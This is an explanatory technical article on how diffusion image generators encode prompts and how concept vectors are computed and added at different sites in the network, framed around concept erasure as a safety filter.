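# Steering image generators with concept vectors, and what it means for safety filters

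## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a number of passes until a picture is left. The model represents both the words and the picture as long lists of numbers, and a concept such as glasses or watercolour often corresponds to a direction in those numbers, called a concept vector or steering vector. Steering means adding or subtracting this vector to change the picture without changing the model's weights (the values it learned in training).

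Subtracting a direction can take the glasses off a face, so subtracting another might keep nudity or violence out of pictures without retraining the model. Steering would then work alongside safety filters, which are separate checks that block a prompt before generation or an image after it. How much protection steering gives depends on the generator's design and on who controls the computer the generator runs on.

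### Words into vectors

Software first cuts a prompt such as "a watercolour of a cat wearing glasses" into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A text encoder, a neural network usually trained earlier for a different purpose, then turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers for "glasses" also depend on other words in the prompt. Together, the lists form the text embedding, which the image generator receives instead of the words.

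In Stable Diffusion 3, the embedding of a seven-word prompt is a table of 154 rows with 4,096 numbers in each, or about 630,000 numbers in total (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). Padding fills the rows that the words leave empty. The model also gets a single "pooled" vector of 2,048 numbers, a coarse summary of the whole prompt.

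A vector is a list of numbers. One can draw a vector of two numbers as an arrow, so (3, 4) goes three units to the right and four up. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, by Pythagoras' theorem. Dividing both numbers by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one in the same direction. Vectors add entry by entry, so (3, 4) + (1, 0) = (4, 4). Multiplying a vector by a number stretches or shrinks the arrow, and a negative number also reverses its direction.

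The dot product compares two vectors. Multiply the matching entries and add up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

The dot product of a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0) is 3. When b has length one, the dot product measures how far a reaches along b's direction. A dot product of zero means the vectors are at right angles, and a negative value means they point in broadly opposite directions. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, a similarity score between −1 and 1.

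Suppose that (1, 0) is the direction for glasses. The vector (3, 4) then contains three units of glasses, and subtracting 3 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which has none and is otherwise unchanged. The arithmetic is the same for a vector of 4,096 numbers. In a real model, a concept rarely lines up with a single entry, so researchers have to estimate its direction, usually from pairs of prompts with and without the concept. They also have to test whether removing the concept leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

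### Noise into a picture

Most of these generators work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand it again. They then ran the whole diffusion process on the latent. Stable Diffusion grew out of this work. In Stable Diffusion 3, the autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and stores 16 numbers per cell, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with about 262,000 numbers instead of 3.1 million. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an autoencoder that shrinks each side by a factor of 16 and stores 64 numbers per cell, which gives the same total with a quarter as many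 cells.

To train the generator, engineers mix latents of real images with noise and have the network learn to undo the mixing. Stable Diffusion 3 mixes along a straight line:

z = (1 − t) · x + t · ε

Here x is the clean latent, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (all picture) to 1 (all noise). The network receives z, t and the text embedding, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. Older diffusion models, including Rombach and colleagues' model, predict the noise itself.

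Generation goes the other way. The computer starts with a grid of pure noise, uses the network to predict the direction, takes a small step against it, and repeats. Each repetition is called a denoising step. For example, if a number in the grid is 1.0 in the noise and should be 0.2 in the finished picture, the direction is 0.8, and ten equal steps subtract 0.08 each. The network has to estimate the 0.2, which it isn't given. At the start, its best estimate is an average over all the pictures that would fit the prompt. The estimate sharpens as the latent does, so one step is seldom enough. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into the pixels of the watercolour cat in a single pass.

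The cat in the picture changes with the starting noise. Running the model again with the same noise and settings produces the same cat, so researchers can keep both fixed, add steering, and attribute any change in the picture to the steering.

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, note that early steps set an image's layout and late ones refine its detail, so the cat's position is settled well before its whiskers. They used 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Many developers also offer a distilled version, a copy trained to reach a similar result in fewer steps. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports timings for a base model at 50 steps and a distilled one at 16, and the Qwen team reduced the number of steps from 40 to 4. A method that intervenes at selected steps has few to choose from in a four-step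 model.

### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

There are two main designs for the network that does the denoising, and they let the text in differently.

The older design is the U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid through a series of layers to a coarse version and then enlarges it again. Its makers insert cross-attention layers, through which regions of the image take in information from the prompt. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

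Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position in the image supplies a query vector (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which scores how well each position matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores moderate. The softmax function then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the position receives a mix of the values in those proportions. A spot near the cat's eyes might take 70 percent of its mix from "glasses" and most of the rest from "cat".

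These weights form a map for each word, and the maps are often easy to interpret. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), the maps for "cat" and "bird" cover the parts of the image where the cat and the bird appear. Information flows only from the text to the image, so the text embedding stays the same in every layer and at every step.

In a diffusion transformer, the row for "glasses" changes from block to block as it picks up information from the half-finished picture. Esser and colleagues cut the latent into patches of two by two cells, which makes 4,096 image tokens for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and join these to the text tokens in one sequence. In joint attention, every token can draw on every other, whether it comes from the text or the image. Text and image tokens have separate weights and interact only in the attention operation. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, begins with blocks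 of this kind, which *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) calls double-stream. It also has single-stream blocks, where text and image tokens share weights.

The text also enters the network through the pooled vector. This vector and the number that marks the current denoising step together adjust the activations (the numbers at a given point inside the network while it runs) in every block. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, stresses how much the pooled vector compresses the text, since it represents an entire caption with one vector of fixed length, while the token rows keep the features of individual words. In a U-Net, the cross-attention layers are an obvious place to steer, but FLUX.1 has none. Konovalova and colleagues therefore had to look for a new place, and they ended up steering both the text tokens and the pooled vector.

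Joint attention mostly works better than cross-attention, but the evidence is more mixed than the field's wholesale move to transformers suggests. When Esser and colleagues trained the alternatives on the same set of captioned images, their joint-attention design, with separate weights for text and image, beat a transformer with cross-attention. A plain transformer that put text and image in one sequence with shared weights did worse than the cross-attention version. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) reports a stricter comparison of four models trained from scratch on equal budgets. Putting text and image in the same sequence helped with both text encoders tested, but the size of the gain depended on the encoder. On GenEval, which tests whether objects, counts and colours match the prompt, the score rose from 65.5 to 68.5 with a large vision-language model as encoder, but by only 0.6 with a smaller text-only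 one.

### Which encoder reads the prompt

Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and a U-Net three times as large. The transformer models added T5, a text-only language model from Google. FLUX.1 takes its token rows from T5 and its pooled vector from CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large uses two versions of CLIP together with the largest T5, according to *DiT-Reward* (2026).

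Esser and colleagues measured what T5 contributes by switching it off in a trained model and asking people to compare the pictures with and without it. The version without T5 won 50 percent of comparisons on looks, which is a tie, 46 percent on following the prompt, and 38 percent on spelling out written text. So CLIP alone can convey plain concepts, and anyone who wants to remove glasses by editing the embedding has to account for more than one encoder that represents them.

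Since 2025 many developers have dropped both in favour of general language models. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles text and images, partly because its representations of language and pictures are already aligned (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen-Image-2.0 uses the newer Qwen3-VL. *SeFi-Image* (2026) also uses Qwen3-VL and joins the activations from several of its layers into one embedding, much as FLUX.2 does with its own encoder. *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters, and reports that a generator trained only on English captions accepted prompts in other languages.

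Stronger encoders have not solved every problem. *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) still lists counting, spatial relations and matching attributes to objects as common failures. Researchers must also recompute steering directions when they switch encoders, because each encoder has its own space of numbers. A direction for glasses in CLIP's embedding has no meaning in Qwen3-VL's.

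Several recent systems also rewrite the prompt before encoding it. In Qwen-Image-2.0, a separate language model expands a short request into a detailed description that includes lighting, materials and layout. The text that reaches the encoder may be several times longer than what the user typed.

### Classifier-free guidance

Used just as it was trained, a diffusion model tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022), which used class labels, such as a breed of dog, instead of prompts. Ho and Salimans randomly removed the label from some training examples, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it. Esser and colleagues do the same with text, blanking each of their three encoders independently 46.4 percent of the time, so the network receives no prompt at all in about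 one case in ten.

At every denoising step the computer then runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = v₀ + s · (v₁ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the prediction without the prompt, v₁ is the prediction with it, and s is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans write the formula as (1 + w) · v₁ − w · v₀, which is equivalent when s = 1 + w, and papers use both conventions. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the result moves past that prediction, further from the one without the prompt. If one entry is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7, well beyond either of the network's predictions.

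A higher guidance scale makes pictures of, say, a cat wearing glasses match the prompt more closely but look more alike. In a toy example with three classes, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance pushes each class away from the other two and concentrates it in a smaller region.

The formula is already a kind of vector arithmetic, since it takes the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, multiplies it by a number and adds it back. Concept vectors apply the same idea to embeddings and activations. Guidance also changes the effect of steering. As Meral and colleagues point out, it multiplies a change in the prompted prediction by s and a change in the unprompted one by 1 − s, or 5 and −4 when s = 5. If steering shifts both predictions by the same amount, the two effects mostly cancel and the shift keeps its original size. If steering shifts only the prompted prediction,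 the shift becomes five times as large. Comparing steering strengths between two papers therefore requires knowing which predictions each one shifted.

Some distilled models need one pass per step instead of two. FLUX.1-dev, for example, learned to imitate the guided result. Konovalova and colleagues ran it for 28 steps at a guidance scale of 3.5. They ran the faster FLUX.1-schnell for 4 steps with the scale at zero, because that model has a fixed level of guidance built in.

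### Where a safeguard can act

The pipeline leaves three places for a safeguard once the model exists. (Developers can also act earlier: Esser and colleagues removed sexually explicit images from their training data.)

A safety filter can check the prompt's words or their embedding and refuse a request before the computationally intensive image generation begins, but it has to judge the request without seeing the picture. If the system rewrites prompts, its operator must also decide whether to check what the user typed or what the rewriter produced. If the filter checks only the typed version, it never examines the text the generator receives.

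A safety filter can act inside the model, for example by steering generation or by changing the weights so that the model loses a concept. Researchers call both methods concept erasure. The user still gets a picture, ideally the one they asked for without the unwanted part.

A safety filter can also act on the finished image, using a classifier to examine the pixels. This check depends on the image the model produced rather than the wording of the prompt, but the model has to generate each image in full before the filter can reject it.

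All of this assumes that someone other than the user runs the software. In a hosted service, the user sends text and perhaps reference images, and gets images back. The embeddings, activations and filters stay on the provider's machines. With open weights, the user can download the model, run it on their own computer, read or change any number in it, or delete the line of code that calls the filter.

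The same model is often available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Black Forest Labs sells access to FLUX 3 Image Klein from $0.009 per image and also gives away the weights, which run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 is of similar size and also runs on a home graphics card, according to Martindale (2026) in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Konovalova and colleagues intend their method for hosted models, because it leaves the concept in the weights, and they recommend it as a complement to methods that change the weights.

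### Benchmarks and measures

Studies of these safeguards rely on the same few tests. I2P is a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Each prompt has a fixed seed for the starting noise. NudeNet is an image classifier that finds exposed body parts; Konovalova and colleagues count a detection when its confidence reaches 0.6. Q16 is a classifier for inappropriate images in general, including violent ones.

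These measures only count bad pictures, so a model that produced nothing but grey images would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore also measure how the safeguard affects ordinary pictures, often using captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of a reference set, and lower is better. FID scores from different papers are hard to compare because the image features used to compute them vary. CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, and higher is better.

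## How a concept vector is computed from paired prompts

A researcher can find the direction for glasses by running a set of prompts that mention glasses, running the same prompts without the mention, and subtracting the second set's average activations from the first's. If the prompts match well, the difference represents glasses and little else, so most of the skill is in writing the prompts.

### From word vectors to activations

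The idea is older than diffusion models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that word vectors allow rough arithmetic, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Two years later Alec Radford and colleagues did the same with pictures from a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading type of image generator at the time. They subtracted a man without glasses from a man with glasses and added a woman without glasses, and the network produced a woman with glasses. *From Weights to Activations*, a survey by Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), traces the roots of steering to such experiments.

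A GAN makes its picture from a single vector, which is the obvious place to do the arithmetic. Diffusion models have no such obvious place, but in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found a suitable one in the U-Net's bottleneck, the coarse layer in the middle of the network. They named it h-space. The same direction there has the same effect on different pictures, a longer vector has a stronger effect, and adding two directions together changes both attributes.

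Kwon and colleagues searched for each direction by optimisation, guided by CLIP. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) instead averages the difference in bottleneck activations between generated faces with and without an attribute. The direction for smiling stabilised after a few examples, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200.

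Researchers on language models arrived at nearly the same formula that year. Activation addition, introduced by Alexander Turner and colleagues, subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and adds the result to the model's activations as it generates text. Nina Rimsky and colleagues then averaged the differences over a dataset of pairs. Researchers soon brought the method back to image generators. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) steered both kinds of model with one technique in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, and Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) applied averaged differences to cross-attention layers in *CASteer*.

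All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction. Ostermann and colleagues point out that the hypothesis need not hold exactly or for every concept. Steering only requires that adding a vector have a predictable effect in enough places in a model.

### The calculation

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write contrast pairs, such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a woman with glasses".
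2. Run both prompts of each pair from the same starting noise.
3. Record the activations h at a chosen layer.
4. Average h over the prompts with the concept, average it over the prompts without, and subtract.
5. Divide the result by its length.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write the fourth step as

s = E[h | concept] − E[h | no concept]

where E[…] means the average and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that there are two pairs and that h has only three numbers:

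| | With glasses | Without glasses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 5, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 6, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | (3, 5, 0) |
| Average | (3.5, 5.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (3, 4, 0) |

The mean difference is (3, 4, 0), and subtracting one average from the other gives the same vector. Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The third number, which might represent the background, differs between the pairs but is the same for both prompts in a pair, so it cancels out. The second number rises by 3 in one pair and by 5 in the other, so the average increase is 4.

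Scaling the vector to unit length makes a steering strength of 5 move the activations equally far for any concept. It also discards the vector's original length, which measures how far apart the two groups of activations are on average. The dot products of the four activations with (0.6, 0.8, 0) average 6.5 with glasses and 1.5 without, so the discarded length is 5. Moving a typical face without glasses to where the faces with glasses lie therefore takes a steering strength of 5.

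There is also a statistical reason to use the difference between averages. Let C be 1 for prompts with the concept and 0 for the others, and let p be the share of prompts with it. The covariance between h and C, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is then

Cov(h, C) = p(1 − p) · s

With complete pairs, p is one half, so the covariance is s/4. Each entry of s therefore shows how strongly one number in the activations varies with the concept, and entries for unrelated numbers are near zero. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues prove that removing the component along s eliminates this covariance with the smallest possible average change to the activations. The proof assumes that the activations average zero, have equal variance and don't correlate with one another. Real activations seldom meet these conditions, so the mean difference is usually only an approximation to the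 best direction.

In practice, h is a table with a row of numbers for every token or image patch at every denoising step, and researchers condense it in different ways. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues average over the image patches and keep one vector per layer and step, so a model with 20 such layers running for 30 steps would need 600 vectors. Konovalova and colleagues keep a separate vector for each text token in each block they steer. They calculate these vectors only at the first denoising step and reuse them at all later steps, which in their tests worked as well as calculating a fresh set for every step.

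### What makes a good pair

Starting both prompts from the same noise reduces random differences between the two runs. With different noise, the runs would produce different faces in different poses, and the subtraction would capture those differences along with the glasses. At the first step, both runs receive an identical latent, so any difference in the activations must come from the prompt. In later steps the images diverge, and the difference can also include a change in pose. The noise doesn't affect a vector computed from the text embedding alone, because the text encoder never receives it.

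Changing only the words that express the concept controls for everything else in the prompt. Konovalova and colleagues start from a neutral base prompt and insert the concept with a fixed template. An object becomes "{base} with {concept}" and a style becomes "{base}, {concept} style", so "an elephant" turns into "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Adding the words at the end also helps a method that uses one vector per token, because the earlier words stay in the same rows and the subtraction compares each of them with itself. The two prompts still differ in length, since the one with the concept is always longer.

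The prompts "an elderly man with glasses" and "a man" are a poor pair because they differ in age as well as glasses. Suppose the third number in the worked example represents age, and "elderly" raises it by 2. The activations with glasses become (4, 5, 3) and (3, 6, 4), and the mean difference becomes (3, 4, 2). Adding this vector to a face would add glasses but also make the person look older, and subtracting it to remove glasses would make the person look younger.

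Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of each prompt's peculiarities. Adding glasses to a cat changes the activations slightly differently from adding them to a chemist, so a vector from one pair includes effects specific to that pair. If these deviations are independent, the error in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so using four times as many pairs halves it. Averaging can't remove an error that all the pairs share. If "elderly" appears on only one side of every pair, the vector will mix age with glasses, even with a thousand pairs.

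Haas and colleagues measured how far such mixing can go, using generated faces rather than prompts. A classifier scored the faces by attribute, and those with the highest and lowest scores formed the two groups. The groups weren't matched for age, so any link between age and glasses in the training photographs could enter the vector. When the researchers added the glasses vector to random faces, CLIP's score for glasses changed by 0.32 on average, but its scores for age and gender changed by 0.68 and 0.66. CLIP may be more sensitive to some attributes than to others, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the vector clearly changed a lot besides the glasses.

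They corrected this by removing the glasses vector's components along the vectors for the other attributes. The effect on age fell to 0.13 and the effect on gender to 0.07, while the effect on glasses rose slightly, to 0.38. But the effect on hats grew from 0.14 to 0.36, even though hats were one of the attributes they had tried to separate out.

Matched prompts avoid the problem of mismatched groups, but they don't remove associations inside the model. If the model tends to draw people with glasses as older, two prompts that differ only in whether they mention glasses will still produce pictures that differ in age.

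### How many pairs

Konovalova and colleagues use 20 pairs for concrete concepts such as objects and 135 for nudity. Presumably nudity needs more because an abstract concept can take many forms, while glasses look much the same from one picture to the next. If the pairs varied equally in both cases, using 135 instead of 20 would cut the error by a factor of about 2.6. Either number requires little computation. The method needs activations from only the first step, so 20 pairs take as few as 40 passes through the network, fewer than some models need for a single picture.

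The number of prompts varies widely in other studies. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues illustrate the method with a single pair ("A picture of a man" with and without "baroque style") but recommend using several to make the direction more precise. For their experiments with styles, Rodríguez and colleagues took 2,048 captions of everyday photographs and appended tags written by a language model.

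An ordinary average also gives every example the same weight, however well it expresses the concept. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, argue that the result picks up unrelated concepts and that a few tokens can dominate it. They estimate how much each example contributes to the model's representation of the concept and give the influential ones more weight, separately at each layer. This worked better than equal weighting for reducing toxic text, introducing objects and increasing truthfulness, though all three tests used language models. The method is also more complicated than a subtraction, because estimating influence requires gradients and an approximation of the curvature of the model's loss.

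### Directions learned by optimisation

Researchers can also find a direction by optimising a vector or by using dictionary methods, which include sparse autoencoders. Ostermann and colleagues compare these with difference-based methods for language models. They rate difference-based methods well for needing little compute and data, optimised vectors as mixed on both, and dictionary methods poorly on both. But the evidence that a vector generalises to new settings is mixed for difference-based methods and better for the other two.

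Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, learn a vector from pictures that the model itself generates. For glasses, the procedure would start with images for the prompt "a photo of a face with glasses". The software adds noise to these images and has the same model predict the noise, but now with the prompt "a photo of a face" and an extra vector c added in the U-Net's bottleneck. The prompt no longer mentions glasses, though the images still show them. Training then adjusts c to make the prediction error as small as possible:

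error = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, prompt without glasses, c)‖²

Here x_t is the noisy image at step t, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of the added noise ε. Training changes only c, not the model's weights, so the error falls furthest when c encodes what the prompt left out.

The method needs no labels or classifier, but each new concept requires its own images and training run. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) puts the requirement at 1,000 pairs of images per concept. The method can also go wrong in the same way as a carelessly chosen pair of prompts. If most of the generated faces with glasses are old, training can produce a vector that also encodes age, because such a vector will reduce the error further.

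Li and colleagues found that learning a concept's vector and reversing its sign suppressed the concept less effectively than learning an opposite vector from safe images. They generated those images with a negative prompt (a text that guidance steers the picture away from). The finding is also relevant to the subtraction method, because it shows that, at least for learned vectors, subtracting a concept isn't always the exact opposite of adding it.

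### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder doesn't start from a particular concept. It learns a large set of features from many activations at once, and users look for the ones they want afterwards. Kim and Ghadiyaram trained theirs on CLIP activations from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Leaving out the constant terms, it computes

z = Top-k(ReLU(W_enc · x)) and x̂ = W_dec · z

The first matrix, W_enc, turns the 768 numbers for a token (x) into 3,072 feature values. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and Top-k keeps only the 32 largest. The second matrix, W_dec, reconstructs x from those 32 features, and training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognisable. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction.

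To steer, a user types a phrase for the concept, such as "minimalist". The autoencoder converts its embedding x_C into features and back into a vector, which the software multiplies by the steering strength λ and adds to the prompt's embedding:

x_steered = x + W_dec · (λ · z(x_C))

A positive λ makes the picture more minimalist, and a negative λ makes it more ornate. The method uses no contrast pairs, which saves work, but the vector then keeps features that the phrase shares with every other phrase, which a second prompt would cancel out.

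Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder for 10,000 steps on a total of 400 million tokens, but the text was much less varied than that number suggests. For removing unsafe content they used only the I2P prompts, so the same tokens must have been repeated many times. For styles they used about 4,000 prompts written by ChatGPT, 100 for each of 40 photographic styles, and a much larger set of 49,152 features. Once the autoencoder is trained, a new concept needs no further training, provided that the training prompts covered it. The I2P autoencoder could also steer towards "winter" and "full shot", which Kim and Ghadiyaram attribute to such words in the I2P prompts.

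One sparse autoencoder can work with every generator that uses the same text encoder, which was a bigger advantage when most generators used CLIP. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders are unstable to train and that their features can't be chosen in advance. Someone who wants to remove one known object can write 20 prompt pairs instead of training an autoencoder. For dozens of concepts, a single long training run may be the better choice.

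### Transport maps

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this can push activations outside the range in which the model normally works, because activations with a concept may also be more spread out, or less, than those without it. They use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For each number a in the activations, they fit a map that can stretch as well as shift:

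T(a) = ωa + β

Suppose that one number takes the values 1, 2 and 3 for plain prompts and 4, 6 and 8 for the same prompts in watercolour style. The averages are 2 and 6, so the mean difference adds 4 to each plain value and gives 5, 6 and 7. These values have the right average but are too close together. The map with ω = 2 and β = 2 multiplies each plain value by 2 and adds 2, which gives exactly 4, 6 and 8. To find ω and β, the software sorts both lists, pairs their values in order, and fits a straight line to the pairs. If ω is 1, the map just adds the mean difference.

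The method uses two sets of prompts, which don't have to form pairs because of the sorting. A formula gives ω and β directly, so there is no training by gradient descent. The software fits the layers in order, applying each layer's maps before it measures the next, because changing an early layer alters what later layers receive. LinEAS, a later method that Dixon and colleagues build on, optimises all the layers together instead.

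A steering strength between 0 and 1 blends the original activation with the transported one. At full strength on SDXL, a CLIP classifier recognised the requested style in about 95 percent of images, up from about 12 percent. The images kept about 80 percent of their similarity to the original prompt.

The full map's advantage over a plain mean difference depends on the task. When Rodríguez and colleagues used both to reduce toxic text from the language model Gemma 2, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.17 percent to 0.54 percent with the mean difference and 0.56 percent with the full map. The map's main benefit was a more predictable strength setting. When they introduced new concepts into text, the map worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, while the mean difference needed about 2.5.

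## Where in the model the vector is added

Anyone who wants to remove glasses from a picture has to decide where in the network to record the activations and subtract the vector. Researchers mostly use five sites, listed here roughly in the order in which information flows:

| Site | Models that have it | When the software adds the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | All | Once, before generation |
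| Pooled embedding | SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, but not many newer models | Once, before generation |
| U-Net bottleneck | U-Nets | At every step |
| Cross-attention outputs | U-Nets and some transformers, such as SANA | In every steered layer at every step |
| Text stream | Transformers with joint attention | In chosen blocks at every step |

### The text embedding

The text embedding is the simplest place to add the vector. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the changed embedding at every step, so one edit can affect everything from the layout to the finest detail. In a diffusion transformer, the edit only sets the text tokens' starting values, which each block then rewrites. The embedding also contains no information about the half-finished picture, so a vector added there can't target one region or respond to how the picture is turning out.

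Changing only one attribute is also difficult because each word's embedding depends on the other words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, subtracted the CLIP embeddings of two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a direction. This changed the intended attribute but also others, and the pictures ended up very different from the originals. Each direction came from only one pair of prompts, so averaging over more pairs might have helped. The team instead learned the direction by optimisation.

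### The pooled embedding

In FLUX.1, the pooled vector acts on every block through a vector y, which scales and shifts the activations s:

Mod(s, y) = α(y) · s + β(y)

Steering the pooled vector therefore affects the whole network with almost no extra computation. But y is the same for every token, so the vector can't target a particular word or region, even if its effect appears in only one place.

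Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much the pooled vector matters by setting it to zero. In FLUX.1-schnell, the CLIP score fell from 30.1 to 29.0 for prompts of 10 tokens, but only from 33.1 to 32.8 for prompts of 77 tokens. In HiDream-Fast, zeroing the vector made no difference at either length. This helps explain why many newer models leave the pooled vector out.

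A vector that normally does little can still be useful for steering. When Starodubcev and colleagues added the difference between "long hair" and "short hair" at this site, it changed the hair length in the picture. The difference between "modern car" and "old car" changed the car's style. At very high strengths, the images began to depart from the prompt.

Konovalova and colleagues steer the pooled vector in addition to the text stream. They test this on Snoopy, who appears in many studies of concept erasure. Steering only the pooled vector lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 26.5, while steering both lowered it to 18.7.

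### The U-Net's bottleneck

A vector added at the bottleneck changes the model's representation of the image rather than the text. Each position in this coarse layer covers a large part of the image, so a change there can add a smile or a pair of glasses without specifying any pixels.

A vector added at the bottleneck can't control everything in the image, because a U-Net's skip connections carry information from the early layers to the late ones without passing through the middle. Haas and colleagues note that the bottleneck determines most of the high-level content but doesn't completely specify the image. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) makes the same point about diffusion models in general, and contrasts them with earlier generators in which all the information passed through one latent space. Fine texture is therefore probably harder to control from the bottleneck than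 the presence of an object.

Li, Shen and colleagues learn their vectors by optimisation and add the same vector at every step. They rely on Kwon and colleagues' finding that a direction in the bottleneck stays roughly constant during generation. But a diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, so the method doesn't carry over to newer models.

### Cross-attention outputs

*CASteer* steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers. Each transformer block in the models it studies has cross-attention, self-attention (through which image patches exchange information) and a feed-forward network, all of which add their results to a running total. Gaintseva and colleagues chose cross-attention because they regard it as the only place where the prompt enters. SDXL also takes in the prompt through a pooled embedding, but cross-attention is still the main route.

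Cross-attention also produces a separate output for each image patch, so the software can steer some patches more than others. On SDXL, the dot product between the output and the Snoopy vector was high at the first step in the patches that later became Snoopy, and low everywhere in pictures of a dog or of Pikachu. The vector can't directly remove information already in the picture. If an earlier layer or step has begun to form a pair of glasses, self-attention can keep passing that information between patches.

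Gaintseva and colleagues also tried other sites. Steering anything outside cross-attention produced images unlike those the model normally makes. This can't be a general rule, since steering the bottleneck works, but it suggests that their procedure doesn't transfer to other layers without changes. Inside cross-attention, they compared three options, using a CLIP score on a different scale from Konovalova and colleagues':

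| Steered site | Score for Snoopy (lower is better) | Change to pictures of Mickey Mouse (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | – |
| Keys and values | 62.8 | 43.5 |
| Outputs of individual attention heads | 48.9 | 67.3 |
| Output of the whole layer | 48.7 | 68.5 |

Steering the whole layer removed far more of Snoopy than steering the keys and values, though it also changed Mickey more. Steering the layer's individual heads (the parallel attention operations that make up the layer) instead of the whole layer made almost no difference.

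CASteer needs a separate vector for each layer because the layers have different weights and, in a U-Net, often different widths, so a vector from one layer may have the wrong number of entries for another. Using a separate vector for each denoising step makes sense because a layer's output depends on the latent, which is mostly noise at the start and mostly picture at the end, so a direction measured at one stage might not work at the other. *RASteer* (2026), a later method that tries to protect related concepts, still computes a direction for every layer and step.

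Which layers to steer depends on the concept. Steering any single layer of SDXL had a negligible effect, while steering most of them could change the layout and even a person's identity. Steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style about as well as steering all of them, and it altered other artists' styles less. For Snoopy, steering the last 36 layers lowered the score only to 57.2, while steering all layers lowered it to 48.7. Steering the late layers seems to be enough to remove a texture but not a whole character.

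### The text stream of a diffusion transformer

Joint attention has no layer whose output contains only what the prompt contributes. Each image token receives

output = Σ (weight × value) over text tokens + Σ (weight × value) over image tokens

Cross-attention computes only a weighted sum over the text tokens. Joint attention adds a sum over the image tokens and returns the total as a single vector. One softmax sets the weights in both sums, so a change to one affects the other. Separating the sums wouldn't recover a pure text signal, because the text tokens have already absorbed information from the image in earlier blocks. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't evaluated their method on architectures without cross-attention.

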